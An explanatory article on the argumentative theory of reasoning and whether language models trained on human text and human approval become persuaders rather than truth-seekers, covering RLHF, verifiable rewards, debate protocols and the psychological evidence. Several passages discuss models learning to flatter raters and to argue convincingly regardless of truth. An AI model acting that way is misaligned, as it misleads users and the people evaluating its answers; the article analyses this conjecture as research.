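# The argumentative theory of reasoning and language models trained on human persuasive text

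## What is the claim, and how are the models it concerns trained?

The argumentative theory of reasoning, a theory in cognitive science, holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to exchange arguments, which involves finding reasons that will convince others and judging the reasons others offer. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed it in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They contrast it with an older view, which they trace to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, that reasoning helps a lone thinker reach better beliefs and decisions. Their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, gives equal weight to another use of reasoning, justifying oneself to other people, and they call this later version interactionist.

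Some researchers now apply the theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The strongest version of the claim is that people reason in order to persuade and to justify themselves, and language models learn from what people wrote while doing so. Developers then tune many of these models to give answers that people approve of, which rewards answers for being convincing. On this view, the finished model is therefore good at convincing people, and no step of its training aimed at truth.

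Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) come close to this wording in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a paper mostly about computer memory and tacit knowledge. They describe a language model as the arguing side of human reason, learned from its "written residue" and separated from the evaluation that keeps it honest between people. They call such a model a sophist, meaning something that produces belief without knowledge. They say that none of their technical argument depends on this idea, which they label an interpretive conjecture. That label is fair, because each step in the reasoning needs its own evidence.

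The claim involves three questions. What does a model learn from text that people wrote? What does training on approval select for? What happens when two models argue before a judge and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes?

These questions can have different answers. A model might take no particular slant from its training text and still learn to flatter because the people who rated its answers liked hearing that they were right. That explanation doesn't depend on Mercier and Sperber's theory. Or the text might pass on a habit of defending conclusions already reached, and later training on mathematics might weaken that habit. Two one-sided advocates could leave a judge better informed than either would alone, or the judge could end up believing whichever one argues better. A tendency to argue, inherited from human text, need not be a defect. *Let's Argue Both Sides*, a 2024 paper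 on small models, starts from much the same premise and suggests that models which learned from human communication should be capable of quick argumentative thinking, and that prompting them to argue should improve their answers.

### Inferences and arguments

In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier describes a couple, Sarah and Martin, who disagree about which subway line to take. Suppose Sarah is on her way out and means to take line A. She knows where she is going and has made similar trips, so line A comes to mind without deliberation. This is an inference, because her mind drew new information from old without her being aware of how the old supported the new. Martin tells her to take line B. His word alone may not persuade her, so he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. Sarah now has an argument, which is a conclusion with a reason attached, and she can ask whether the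 reason is good, since the line might have reopened.

More formally, Mercier and Sperber define an inference as a process whose output is a conclusion, and an argument as a representation made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it. So the steps by which someone came to a belief need not match the steps of the argument they later give for it. If Martin presses Sarah, she may give a sound argument for line A that played no part in her choosing it.

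Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean finding and evaluating reasons. They regard it as one more kind of inference, one that consists of intuitions about reasons rather than a separate logical faculty that supervises intuition. Sarah, for example, sees that a broken line is a reason to avoid it, but she could not say how she sees this. If she tried to argue for it, her argument would also rest on a step that just struck her as right.

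The distinction matters for language models because people write down arguments far more readily than inferences. Someone who recognises a face, or senses that a proof is wrong, leaves little text about how they did it. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the written record over-represents argument relative to inference.

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "reasoning" differently. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. In this usage, reasoning is whatever a model writes before its answer. Text called reasoning in this sense may contain a search for reasons and an honest evaluation of them, or a defence of the first answer that came up.

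### The half that the slogan leaves out

Almost as soon as the theory appeared, journalists reduced it to the slogan that reason evolved "to win arguments". *Reason Seen More as Weapon Than Path to Truth* (The New York Times, 2011) uses those words, and Mooney (2011) put the idea in a headline, *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?* The slogan has some basis in the abstract of the 2011 article on the theory, which states that skilled arguers "are not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views", but that sentence describes only the person making the argument, not the person listening.

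Mercier objected publicly, and a philosophy blog post, *reason is for arguing* (2011), quotes his correction: "We do not claim that reasoning has nothing to do with the truth." The post interprets the theory as contrasting solitary reasoning with social reasoning, and attributes the contrast between truth and winning to the press.

In their reply to commentators, Mercier and Sperber said this was the misunderstanding they most wanted to correct. They accepted some responsibility for it because their article had given more space to producing arguments than to evaluating them, which they attributed to the research they were reviewing. But evaluation is half of the theory. Speakers want to be believed whether or not their message is true, while listeners gain only if what they accept is mostly true, so listeners have reason to check what they hear. Mercier and Sperber call these checks epistemic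 vigilance. They told Boyd (2018), in *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, that if reasons misled people more often than they informed them, humans would have evolved to stop listening to reasons.

The theory therefore predicts that the same person will behave differently when producing arguments than when evaluating them. People producing arguments should favour their own side, a tendency known as myside bias, and should not worry much about quality. People evaluating someone else's argument should be demanding, but objective enough to accept a strong argument they would rather not hear.

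People write advocacy, but they also evaluate arguments in rebuttals, reviews, corrections and long explanations of why they remain unconvinced. The training text includes both, so a model could learn evaluation as well as advocacy. Anyone who calls a language model a sophist must therefore also assume either that models pick up the advocacy and miss the evaluation, or that later training favours advocacy over evaluation.

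### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this step across the whole collection of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as making the actual text as probable as possible, with each token predicted from the ones before it.

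The collections are very large and contain more than human argument. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports over 10 trillion tokens of text. The listed contents include prose in many languages, software code, mathematical data and synthetic text, meaning text that a program generated. The premise that models learn from what people wrote while persuading one another is true of part of this material, but it need not be true of the code.

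Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, not on whether the text is true or persuasive. A sentence in a crank's pamphlet counts as much as a sentence in a textbook, unless the developer filtered the pamphlet out. The model learns about facts and the ways people argue because this helps it predict text.

The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, calls it "knowledge without behavior". Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model, again by prediction, on examples of instructions with good responses so that it learns to write similar ones.

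Many models then go through approval training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) notes that developers may also collect comparisons from language models instead of people.

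The strong claim depends most on this stage. The training data records the rater's preference but not the reason for it. A rater who knows the subject and checks the answer will tend to prefer the true one, while a rater in a hurry may prefer the one that sounds right. Both preferences are recorded in the same way, so the reward model cannot distinguish them. In Mercier and Sperber's terms, the rater is the listener, whose evaluation is the half of the theory that the slogan omits. How far approval training rewards mere persuasiveness therefore depends on how well the rater evaluates answers.

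For some tasks developers can replace the rater with a program, so the model has nobody to convince. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gives mathematics and code as typical uses. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with a known solution or runs a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who work on such tasks often skip preference tuning, so the last step of the strong claim does not describe every model that developers now build.

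Automatic checking does not necessarily remove the problem. According to the same handbook, reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, so it still depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Chuma and colleagues also point out that a checker evaluates the result of a search and does not supervise its steps. If the program checks only a final number, the explanation around that number can be glib and still pass. And for many questions, such as whether a policy is wise or a historical study is sound, no one has a program that can check the answer, so the developer still has to ask people for their opinion of it.

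In practice the later stages overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. If a finished model argues one-sidedly, a researcher cannot tell from the model alone which stage is responsible.

### Two procedures called debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In model discussion, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read each other's answers or criticisms, and may revise their own. After some rounds, the researchers collect the final answers, often taking a majority vote. The models are not assigned sides, and nobody picks a winner. The literature usually calls this multi-agent debate, although it is more like a study group. Researchers use these terms loosely enough that *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026),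 which cites Mercier and Sperber, has both "collective truth-seeking" and "debate" in its subtitle.

In debate proper, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. The debater that convinces the judge wins, so one that abandons its answer partway through loses.

Discussion and debate divide the work of reasoning differently. In a discussion, every model both produces arguments and evaluates the others' arguments, much as people do when they talk through a problem together. In a debate, the two sides produce arguments and the judge's evaluation decides the outcome, though each debater must also look for flaws in its opponent's case. Results from one procedure are therefore of little use in predicting results from the other. Models that readily correct one another's mistakes in a discussion, where none has a side to defend, might still mislead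 a judge when assigned a side.

Debate can also be used to train models, with wins as the reward. As in approval training, a judge who may be wrong decides what gets reinforced. But debate adds an opponent, so a smooth but false answer also has to withstand criticism from a second model, which earns its own reward by showing the judge the answer's flaws.

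## What does the argumentative theory say, and why would reasoning have evolved that way?

Psychologists often illustrate the weakness of human reasoning with a short arithmetic problem. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The answer that tends to come to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

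Imagine that Nina answers 10 cents and Omar answers 5. According to dual-process theory, the most popular account in psychology, reasoning exists to correct mistakes like Nina's. The theory divides thinking into system 1, which produces quick and effortless intuitions, and system 2, which is slower and more deliberate and can overrule them. Nina knows enough arithmetic to check her answer, so she should find the mistake if she stops to think. Mercier and Sperber instead expect that Nina will probably come up with reasons why the ball costs 10 cents if she thinks about the problem alone, but will probably end up at 5 if she has to talk it over with Omar. Their argument starts from a problem about communication.

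### Why speakers give reasons

Communication lasts only while it benefits both senders and receivers, a principle Mercier and Sperber borrow from the study of animal signals. Speaking and listening both take effort. If receivers regularly lost by listening, they would stop, and senders would then have no reason to send.

Listeners can lose from communication because speakers want to be believed whether or not their message is true. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that the main danger is that other people's interests differ from ours and they sometimes gain by deceiving us. It treats incompetence as a lesser danger because other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't.

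Some animal signals are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden, so carrying one shows that the bird is strong. Human speech has few signals like this. Anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking, but Omar can't prove that the ball costs 5 cents just by saying so. Listeners therefore have to rely on epistemic vigilance.

A listener can check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, or whether the message fits with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues argue that checking the message takes little extra effort, because she has to call up related beliefs anyway to understand it. If the message conflicts with those beliefs, she has to reject it or revise them. If a stranger tells Nina that the ball costs 5 cents, she can ignore him. If her mathematics teacher tells her, she can drop her own answer. But if it is Omar, whom she trusts about as much as she trusts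 herself, neither choice is obviously right.

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people are less careful than this, accepting what they hear automatically and rejecting it only afterwards, if at all. They showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the "false" signal tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna is. They cite a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father". It found no automatic acceptance. This weakens the evidence that people are gullible by default, though it doesn't measure how well their vigilance works. Sperber and colleagues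 compare vigilance to walking down a busy street, where people can trust strangers not to bump into them because everyone is watching where others are going.

Vigilance also blocks true messages. If Nina doesn't trust Omar's arithmetic more than her own, the safe course is to keep her answer, and she stays wrong. Omar loses too, because he wanted her to believe him. Both would gain if he could convince her of a true message without first earning her trust.

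Arguments make this possible. Omar can ask Nina to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, then work out the price of the bat ($1.10) and of the two together ($1.20). She can see that the total is too high. Omar has started from things Nina already accepts and shown her that they don't fit with her answer. Mercier and Sperber describe argument in general this way. The speaker offers premises that the listener believes or will take on trust, and shows that accepting the premises but rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting both.

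Arguments can be less explicit than Omar's. In an example Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara replies only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. She expects Andy to doubt her if she simply says Steve has a girlfriend, so she gives him the evidence and lets him draw the conclusion.

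A listener can judge an argument for herself, so it matters less who is making it. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, point out that a mathematical proof is as convincing to a competent audience when a scoundrel presents it as when an honest person does. They expect trust to affect how much effort a listener puts into following an argument, but to make little difference to whether she finds it good once she has followed it. Dishonest speakers can also argue, but an argument gives the listener more to check than a bare assertion does.

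### What "function" means here

Mercier and Sperber say that the main function of reasoning is exchanging arguments. In biology, which is the sense they use, a trait's function is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted, because it helped organisms survive and reproduce. A trait may have several functions. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but their flat-footed posture suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Similarly, the theory allows that reasoning sometimes helps people who think alone, so it is not contradicted if Nina works out the right price by herself.

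Evolutionary claims like this are easy to make up, and early humans left hardly any archaeological evidence of how they argued. The authors acknowledge that readers may suspect a just-so story. They answer that a mechanism for exchanging arguments should have particular strengths and weaknesses, which psychologists can look for in people today. In their replies to critics, they add that the theory would be weakened by evidence that people are deeply biased against reasons others give to challenge them. Evidence that myside bias affects all human thinking, including perception and memory, would also weaken it, because the bias would then be no special evidence of what reasoning is for.

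### Intuitions about reasons

The theory also differs from dual-process accounts by treating reasoning as a kind of intuition. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, place reasoning within a series of wider categories. The widest is inference, most of which people are unaware of. Intuitions are inferences whose conclusions people are aware of and feel confident in, without being aware of the steps that led to them. Some intuitions are about representations, such as what another person believes or means, and reasoning is the subset that is about reasons.

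Nina has an intuition about a price when 10 cents comes to mind, and an intuition about a reason when Omar leads her to $1.20 and she sees that this counts against 10 cents. Like Sarah with the broken subway line, she may be unable to say how she sees it. Mercier and Sperber illustrate this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which most people find convincing as soon as they consider it, though philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good argument.

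On Mercier and Sperber's account, there is no separate reasoning system supervising intuition that might catch the mistake about the ball. Nina can recognise a good reason against 10 cents when she meets it, but her wrong answer feels right, so she has no particular cause to look for one. Formal logic doesn't supervise intuition either, because in the précis its role is mainly rhetorical. It helps people lay out an argument so that others can see how the premises bear on the conclusion, and Omar's equation would do this well.

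### The predictions

If reasoning evolved for arguing, people should mostly produce reasons for their own side. To persuade someone that the ball costs 10 cents, Nina might say that $1.10 is plainly a dollar and 10 cents. Listing reasons to doubt her answer wouldn't help her. Mercier and Sperber distinguish this myside bias from ordinary trust in one's beliefs. A man who remembers leaving his keys in his trousers sensibly looks there first. The bias begins when he has to defend a claim. People should also be keen to disprove claims they disagree with, so the bias is not a general preference for confirming things. If Omar had said 10 cents and Nina had doubted it, she might have found the mistake quickly.

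The theory also predicts that people's first arguments will often be weak, even though one might expect a mechanism for persuasion to produce strong ones. Strong arguments are hard to find, and a listener who isn't convinced will usually explain why. It therefore takes less effort to begin with whatever comes to mind and improve it if someone objects, which Mercier and Sperber call being lazy "in a smart way". Nina, for example, has no reason to improve her remark about a dollar and 10 cents until she meets Omar.

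The theory predicts that people are more careful when they evaluate reasons others offer to change their minds than when they produce their own. Listeners who accepted weak reasons would have no protection against being misled, and if they rejected every reason that went against their views, they could never learn anything new from argument. So Nina should be able to reject a bad argument for 5 cents and accept Omar's good one. Psychologists call this tendency to be careful with other people's arguments but lax with one's own "selective laziness".

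Critics are most likely to reject the prediction that people evaluate arguments objectively, and Mercier and Sperber concede that it is far from generally accepted. They also limit it in their 2011 article, where they say that people with an opinion to defend tend to treat an opponent's arguments from the start as things to rebut. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because someone who rejects a good argument might be a poor evaluator or might have stopped evaluating and begun to produce counterarguments.

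When Nina works on the problem alone, she both argues for her answer and judges it. She thinks of 10 cents, finds a weak reason for it and hears no objection, so further thought may only make her more confident. The theory allows that people can reason well alone. Sperber and colleagues speculate that people who reason alone often imagine a conversation, by picturing someone they want to convince or switching between points of view. Nina could get to 5 cents by imagining what Omar would say. Mercier and Sperber regard this as a skill that some people acquire with effort, against their natural inclination. They compare the ideal to Sherlock Holmes, who can think of many explanations and test each one, but in a fictional world that Conan Doyle arranged to make this work.

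The same habits do less harm when two people disagree. Nina looks for reasons for 10 cents, Omar looks for reasons for 5, and each examines the other's reasons. Neither has to search both sides, so the bias gives them an efficient division of labour. They could make progress even if both were wrong. If Omar had said 15 cents, each could have shown that the other's total was too high, and they would have had to look for a new answer. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on problems with demonstrable answers, and Mercier and Sperber report that a single group member with the right answer can nearly always convince the others, a pattern researchers call "truth wins".

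This depends on disagreement. If Nina had talked to a friend who also thought of 10 cents, each would have given the other more reasons to believe it, and neither would have objected. The theory predicts that when people who already agree discuss a question, they will become more confident or move to more extreme views, whether or not they were right to begin with.

### Choosing what is easy to defend

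The theory also predicts that when people have no strong intuition, reasoning pushes them towards the option that is easiest to justify, even if another would suit them better. Researchers call this reason-based choice. Nina's reasoning supports her intuition about the ball, but if she were choosing between two bats in a shop and had no clear preference, it should push her towards the one that is easier to justify buying.

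Mercier and Sperber take the idea from earlier work on decision-making. In one experiment they cite, Simonson (1989) asked people to choose between two beers that were about equally popular, one cheaper and the other of higher quality. He also offered some participants a third beer, which cost more than the higher-quality beer and was no better. The third beer gave no information about which of the original two was preferable, but more people now chose the higher-quality one, since they could say that it was as good as the third and cost less. The effect was larger when participants had to justify their choices, and choices made on such grounds fitted less well with the preferences participants had stated beforehand.

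Hsee (1999) offered people a choice between a two-ounce, $2 chocolate shaped like a cockroach and a half-ounce, 50-cent chocolate shaped like a heart. Although 54 per cent thought they would enjoy the heart more, 68 per cent chose the cockroach. Mercier and Sperber argue that people chose it because size and price are easy to point to as reasons, while a feeling of disgust seems irrational and is hard to offer as one.

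In a third case, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked people to imagine that they had just taken a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same bet again. Most accepted if they knew the result of the first bet, whether they had won or lost, but most refused if they didn't know it. A winner can say she is only risking her winnings, and a loser can say she wants to recover her loss. Someone who doesn't know the result can't use either reason, even though she would accept the bet if she knew the result, whatever it was.

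Other theories could explain some of these results. Mercier and Sperber suggest ways to test whether theirs explains a particular mistake. If it does, the mistake should get worse when people must justify their choices, shrink when a second task leaves them less capacity to reason, and not occur in other animals. Mercier and Sperber don't claim that reasons usually mislead people. In their 2011 article, they say that better decisions tend to be easier to justify, and that psychologists find it easier to publish demonstrations of error than reports of success.

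### What changed in 2017

The original theory doesn't quite fit these shoppers and gamblers, because they are preparing to explain themselves rather than trying to change anyone's beliefs about beer or chocolate. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber treat explaining oneself as a separate function of reasoning from persuasion.

The précis's evolutionary argument for it begins with cooperation. Humans cooperate with people outside their families far more than other primates do, so they need to know who is competent and fair. They see only a small part of what others do, and what they see is open to interpretation, so they rely heavily on what people say about one another. Because a bad reputation is harmful, people have an incentive to explain their actions in a favourable light, and others have an incentive to check whether those explanations are any good.

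Suppose Nina works in the shop and charges a customer 10 cents for the ball. When her manager asks why, she says the price list was confusing. She wants the manager to think that a sensible person could have made the same mistake, and is no longer arguing that 10 cents was correct. The manager has to decide whether to believe her justification. The reason she gives may have played no part in causing her mistake, and Mercier and Sperber think this is true of most reasons people give.

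The predictions about bias and laziness stay the same, since people who want to look reasonable won't volunteer evidence that they were foolish. But justification is less closely connected to truth than argument is. Omar's argument succeeds if it convinces Nina that the ball costs 5 cents, while her excuse only has to keep her manager from thinking worse of her.

### The older view and its defenders

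Mercier and Sperber attribute versions of the older view that reasoning serves the lone thinker to psychologists including Daniel Kahneman, Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans. The 2011 article objects that reasoning can introduce new mistakes, and that people who reason about their intuitions tend to rationalise them more than correct them. Myside bias is also hard to explain on this view, because a mechanism for improving one's own beliefs should look for evidence against them. Defenders of the view can say that limited working memory keeps people from considering the other side. Mercier and Sperber reply that people readily find counterarguments to conclusions they dislike, which is no easier than considering the other side of their own view. The précis adds the evolutionary puzzle of why only humans have reasoning if it is such a powerful general tool.

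Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, argues that the traditional approach is a valid way to study something else that people also call reasoning, which includes inferences like the one that leads Nina to 10 cents. Mercier and Sperber accept that psychologists have done important work on such inferences, but say their theory was never about them. They disagree with the traditional view about what Nina does after reaching that answer.

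The article *The enduring enigma of reason* accepts some of the book's account but disputes several of its evolutionary claims. It questions whether reason is a separate module of the mind, whether myside bias is an adaptation, and whether reason must have evolved through benefits to individuals and not to groups. These objections affect the theory's evolutionary explanation more than its predictions. A person could doubt that natural selection favoured myside bias and still expect Nina to defend her answer. Mercier and Sperber say that other theories yield most of their predictions, and that the advantage of theirs is that it explains many separate findings with one idea. Evidence that people behave as predicted therefore only moderately supports the claim about evolution.

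### When argument should lead to truth

Because the theory explains both good and bad results of argument, it needs to specify when each will occur. Mercier and Landemore's *Reasoning Is for Arguing* applies it in this way to political deliberation, where studies had seemed to contradict each other. According to the précis, discussion works best in a small group whose members share some incentives but disagree about something. Other writings by the same authors add further requirements, and together they give the following conditions.

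1. The participants disagree about the question under discussion. They may agree about much else. Mercier and Sperber mention twelve Quakers in Britain who all opposed slavery but disagreed about how to end it, and whose discussions led them to concentrate on the realistic aim of abolishing the slave trade.

2. They share an interest in getting the right answer. Nina and Omar both want to know the price. If Omar were selling the ball and Nina were buying it, each might care more about winning the argument.

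3. They can answer one another. People's first arguments are often weak and improve in response to objections, so a single exchange of prepared statements loses much of the benefit.

4. Someone can explain why the right answer is right. If Omar had guessed 5 cents, he would have had little to say to Nina. The explanation may also have to deal with the listener's particular mistake. Macchi and Bagassi (2015) gave people a problem about a man who buys and sells the same horse twice, and some wrongly counted the higher price of the second purchase as a loss. Seeing the correct calculation didn't change their minds until someone also explained why there was no loss.

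5. The listeners can judge the argument. Nina can check every step of Omar's. Where a question has no provable answer, Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win, but they note that this won't always be enough for the truth to win.

6. The listeners are free to act on their judgement. An employee may agree aloud with a boss's bad reason, and a party member may publicly reject a good argument that privately troubles her. In such cases the outcome reflects their interests as well as the quality of the arguments.

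## How well does the human evidence support the theory?

Psychologists have often used the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966, to study how well small groups reason.

### The four cards

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that if any of these cards has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

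The answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would make the claim false. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K is a consonant, so its number doesn't matter. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the claim allows any letter behind an even number. Most people choose the E, many add the 4, and few think of the 7.

To see why the 7 matters, you have to reason that if a vowel means an even number, and 7 isn't even, the letter behind it can't be a vowel. Logicians call this step modus tollens. Mercier and Sperber cite a review in which an average of 40 per cent of participants failed to take it, even when they were given both premises.

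About 10 per cent of people solve the card task alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that when Moshman and Geil (1998) gave it to students individually and in small groups, between 70 and 80 per cent of those who discussed it got it right. Later studies found smaller but still large gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) recorded 9 per cent correct among people working alone and 50 per cent in groups, and Mercier and colleagues (2016) recorded 20 and 63 per cent.

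Some of this gain is simple arithmetic. If each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of solving the task, at least one of them will solve it in 41 per cent of groups (1 − 0.9⁵). If each has a 20 per cent chance, the figure is 67 per cent. A group could do far better than its average member by adopting the right answer whenever someone has it, though it would still have to recognise that answer among several wrong ones. But Mercier and Sperber report that in many cases nobody starts with the right answer. Instead, several members are partly right and the group keeps the right parts.

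Oaksford and colleagues suggested in 1999 that group members might copy whoever seems cleverest, or that people might try harder in company. On copying, Mercier and Sperber point to transcripts in which most participants gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. Cleverness would also be a poor guide to who had solved the task, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on it. As for effort, decades of research show that groups usually achieve less than their members are capable of, and paying people more rarely improves their reasoning.

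### Arguments or confidence

A group member might also persuade the others by sounding sure. If the people who are right tend to be the most confident, the group would settle on the right answer even if its members couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

Some earlier experiments suggested that confident people can sway others even when they are wrong. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy math problems. When the more confident partner was right, the pair adopted that partner's answer in all 24 cases. When the more confident partner was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that confidence mattered more than correctness during discussion, partly because people who were the only ones with the right answer kept quiet if they weren't sure of it.

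Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it. After each answer, the student read an argument that an earlier participant had given, either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one. The arguments were printed, so they had no tone of voice, and they contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

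The second experiment used a different problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't married, Paul is looking at her. Most people think it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

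Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. People who had been surer of their wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds. In the more confident half, 42 per cent did so, compared with 36 per cent in the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. To check whether the wording of the argument was what persuaded people, the researchers altered the question so that the same argument no longer proved anything. Only one person in 26 was persuaded by it.

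These results are weaker evidence of good human reasoning than they may seem, since about three in five people kept the wrong answer to a short problem after reading a sound argument for the right one. Trouche and colleagues attribute this to the lack of discussion, because readers can't get answers to their objections from a printed argument.

Their third experiment therefore used real conversations. Students at the University of Neuchâtel worked on the problem about Paul and Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. Success rose from 22 to 63 per cent. In 11 of the analysed groups, at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, one person persuaded companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer, which is the opposite of what conformity would produce. In four of the 11, a member with the right answer was not the most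 confident person in the group. Three other groups found the right answer although every member had started with a wrong one.

The researchers excluded one group that rejected the right answer after a member had found it. This group argued that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. That is a fair point, but if the group were included, the count would be 11 groups out of 12.

Afterwards the students worked alone on two new problems. In one, it really was impossible to tell, so a student who had merely learned to answer yes would fail. Thirty-nine per cent solved both. This is well above the original 22 per cent, and copying can't easily explain the increase. But it is well below 63 per cent, so some students had probably agreed to an answer they couldn't have worked out again.

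Trouche and colleagues accept that both arguments and confidence influence groups. They chose problems where arguments should matter most, and counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. Earlier experimenters had often used multiple-choice questions, where some correct answers are lucky guesses that nobody could justify. The results therefore show that people can judge an argument on its content and disregard the speaker's confidence, but they don't show how often people do.

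Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related test in which researchers gave people equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted a great deal. The source didn't seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

### How people treat their own arguments

Arguments can lead people to the truth only if listeners evaluate them reasonably well. The theory also predicts that people will be much less careful with the arguments they produce themselves.

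Early studies concluded that people argue poorly. Perkins (1985) and Kuhn (1991) asked people to think for a few minutes about a question, such as why children fail at school, and then defend their view. Participants gave plausible stories in place of evidence, their arguments were shallow, and they rarely anticipated objections. Mercier and Sperber reply that people do prefer evidence when they have some, and that the experimenters never challenged the weak arguments. In a later experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, participants gave better arguments after debating the topic. People can also find objections to other people's claims. When researchers gave mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all could argue against it.

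In these comparisons, the arguments people produced in one study may have been worse than the ones they evaluated in another. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people evaluate arguments they had written themselves a few minutes earlier.

In one online study, 237 people in the United States worked on five short logic problems. For each problem, they chose one of five answers and wrote down their reasons. A problem of this type might describe a shop that sells apples, none of them organic, and ask what follows for certain about the fruit in the shop. The correct answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic. A tempting wrong answer is that none of it is organic, but the shop may also sell organic pears.

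Then the participants saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or switch. On one problem, the researchers had swapped the two answers. Someone who had said that none of the fruit was organic would see the correct answer presented as hers, and her own answer and argument presented as another participant's. Someone who had answered correctly would instead see a common wrong answer presented as hers.

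At the end, Trouche and colleagues described the trick and asked who had noticed it. About half said they had, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. A second experiment with 174 new participants produced very similar results.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument (among those who hadn't noticed) | 56% | 58% |
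| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

More than half of the people who did not notice the swap rejected an argument they had written themselves, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

The second experiment added a step to find out what people do while writing an argument. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could change their minds. Few did, and they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (13 per cent against 17 per cent). Writing an argument therefore did not help them tell their good answers from their bad ones, although many could do so later when they took the argument for someone else's. This also answers the objection that people did better later only because they had seen the problems before, since seeing them a second time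 while writing had brought no improvement.

One reason for caution, raised in Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, is that the people who noticed the trick tended to do well on the logic problems, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of those who had the right answer noticed, compared with 41 per cent of those who had it wrong. Inattention could explain why people accepted a false reminder of their own answer, but it doesn't so easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. The better reasoners may still behave differently, which the experiment can't settle.

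The participants were also far from ideal judges of arguments. About two in five of those who had written a sound argument rejected it when they thought it came from someone else, and kept a wrong answer that the study had falsely presented as their own.

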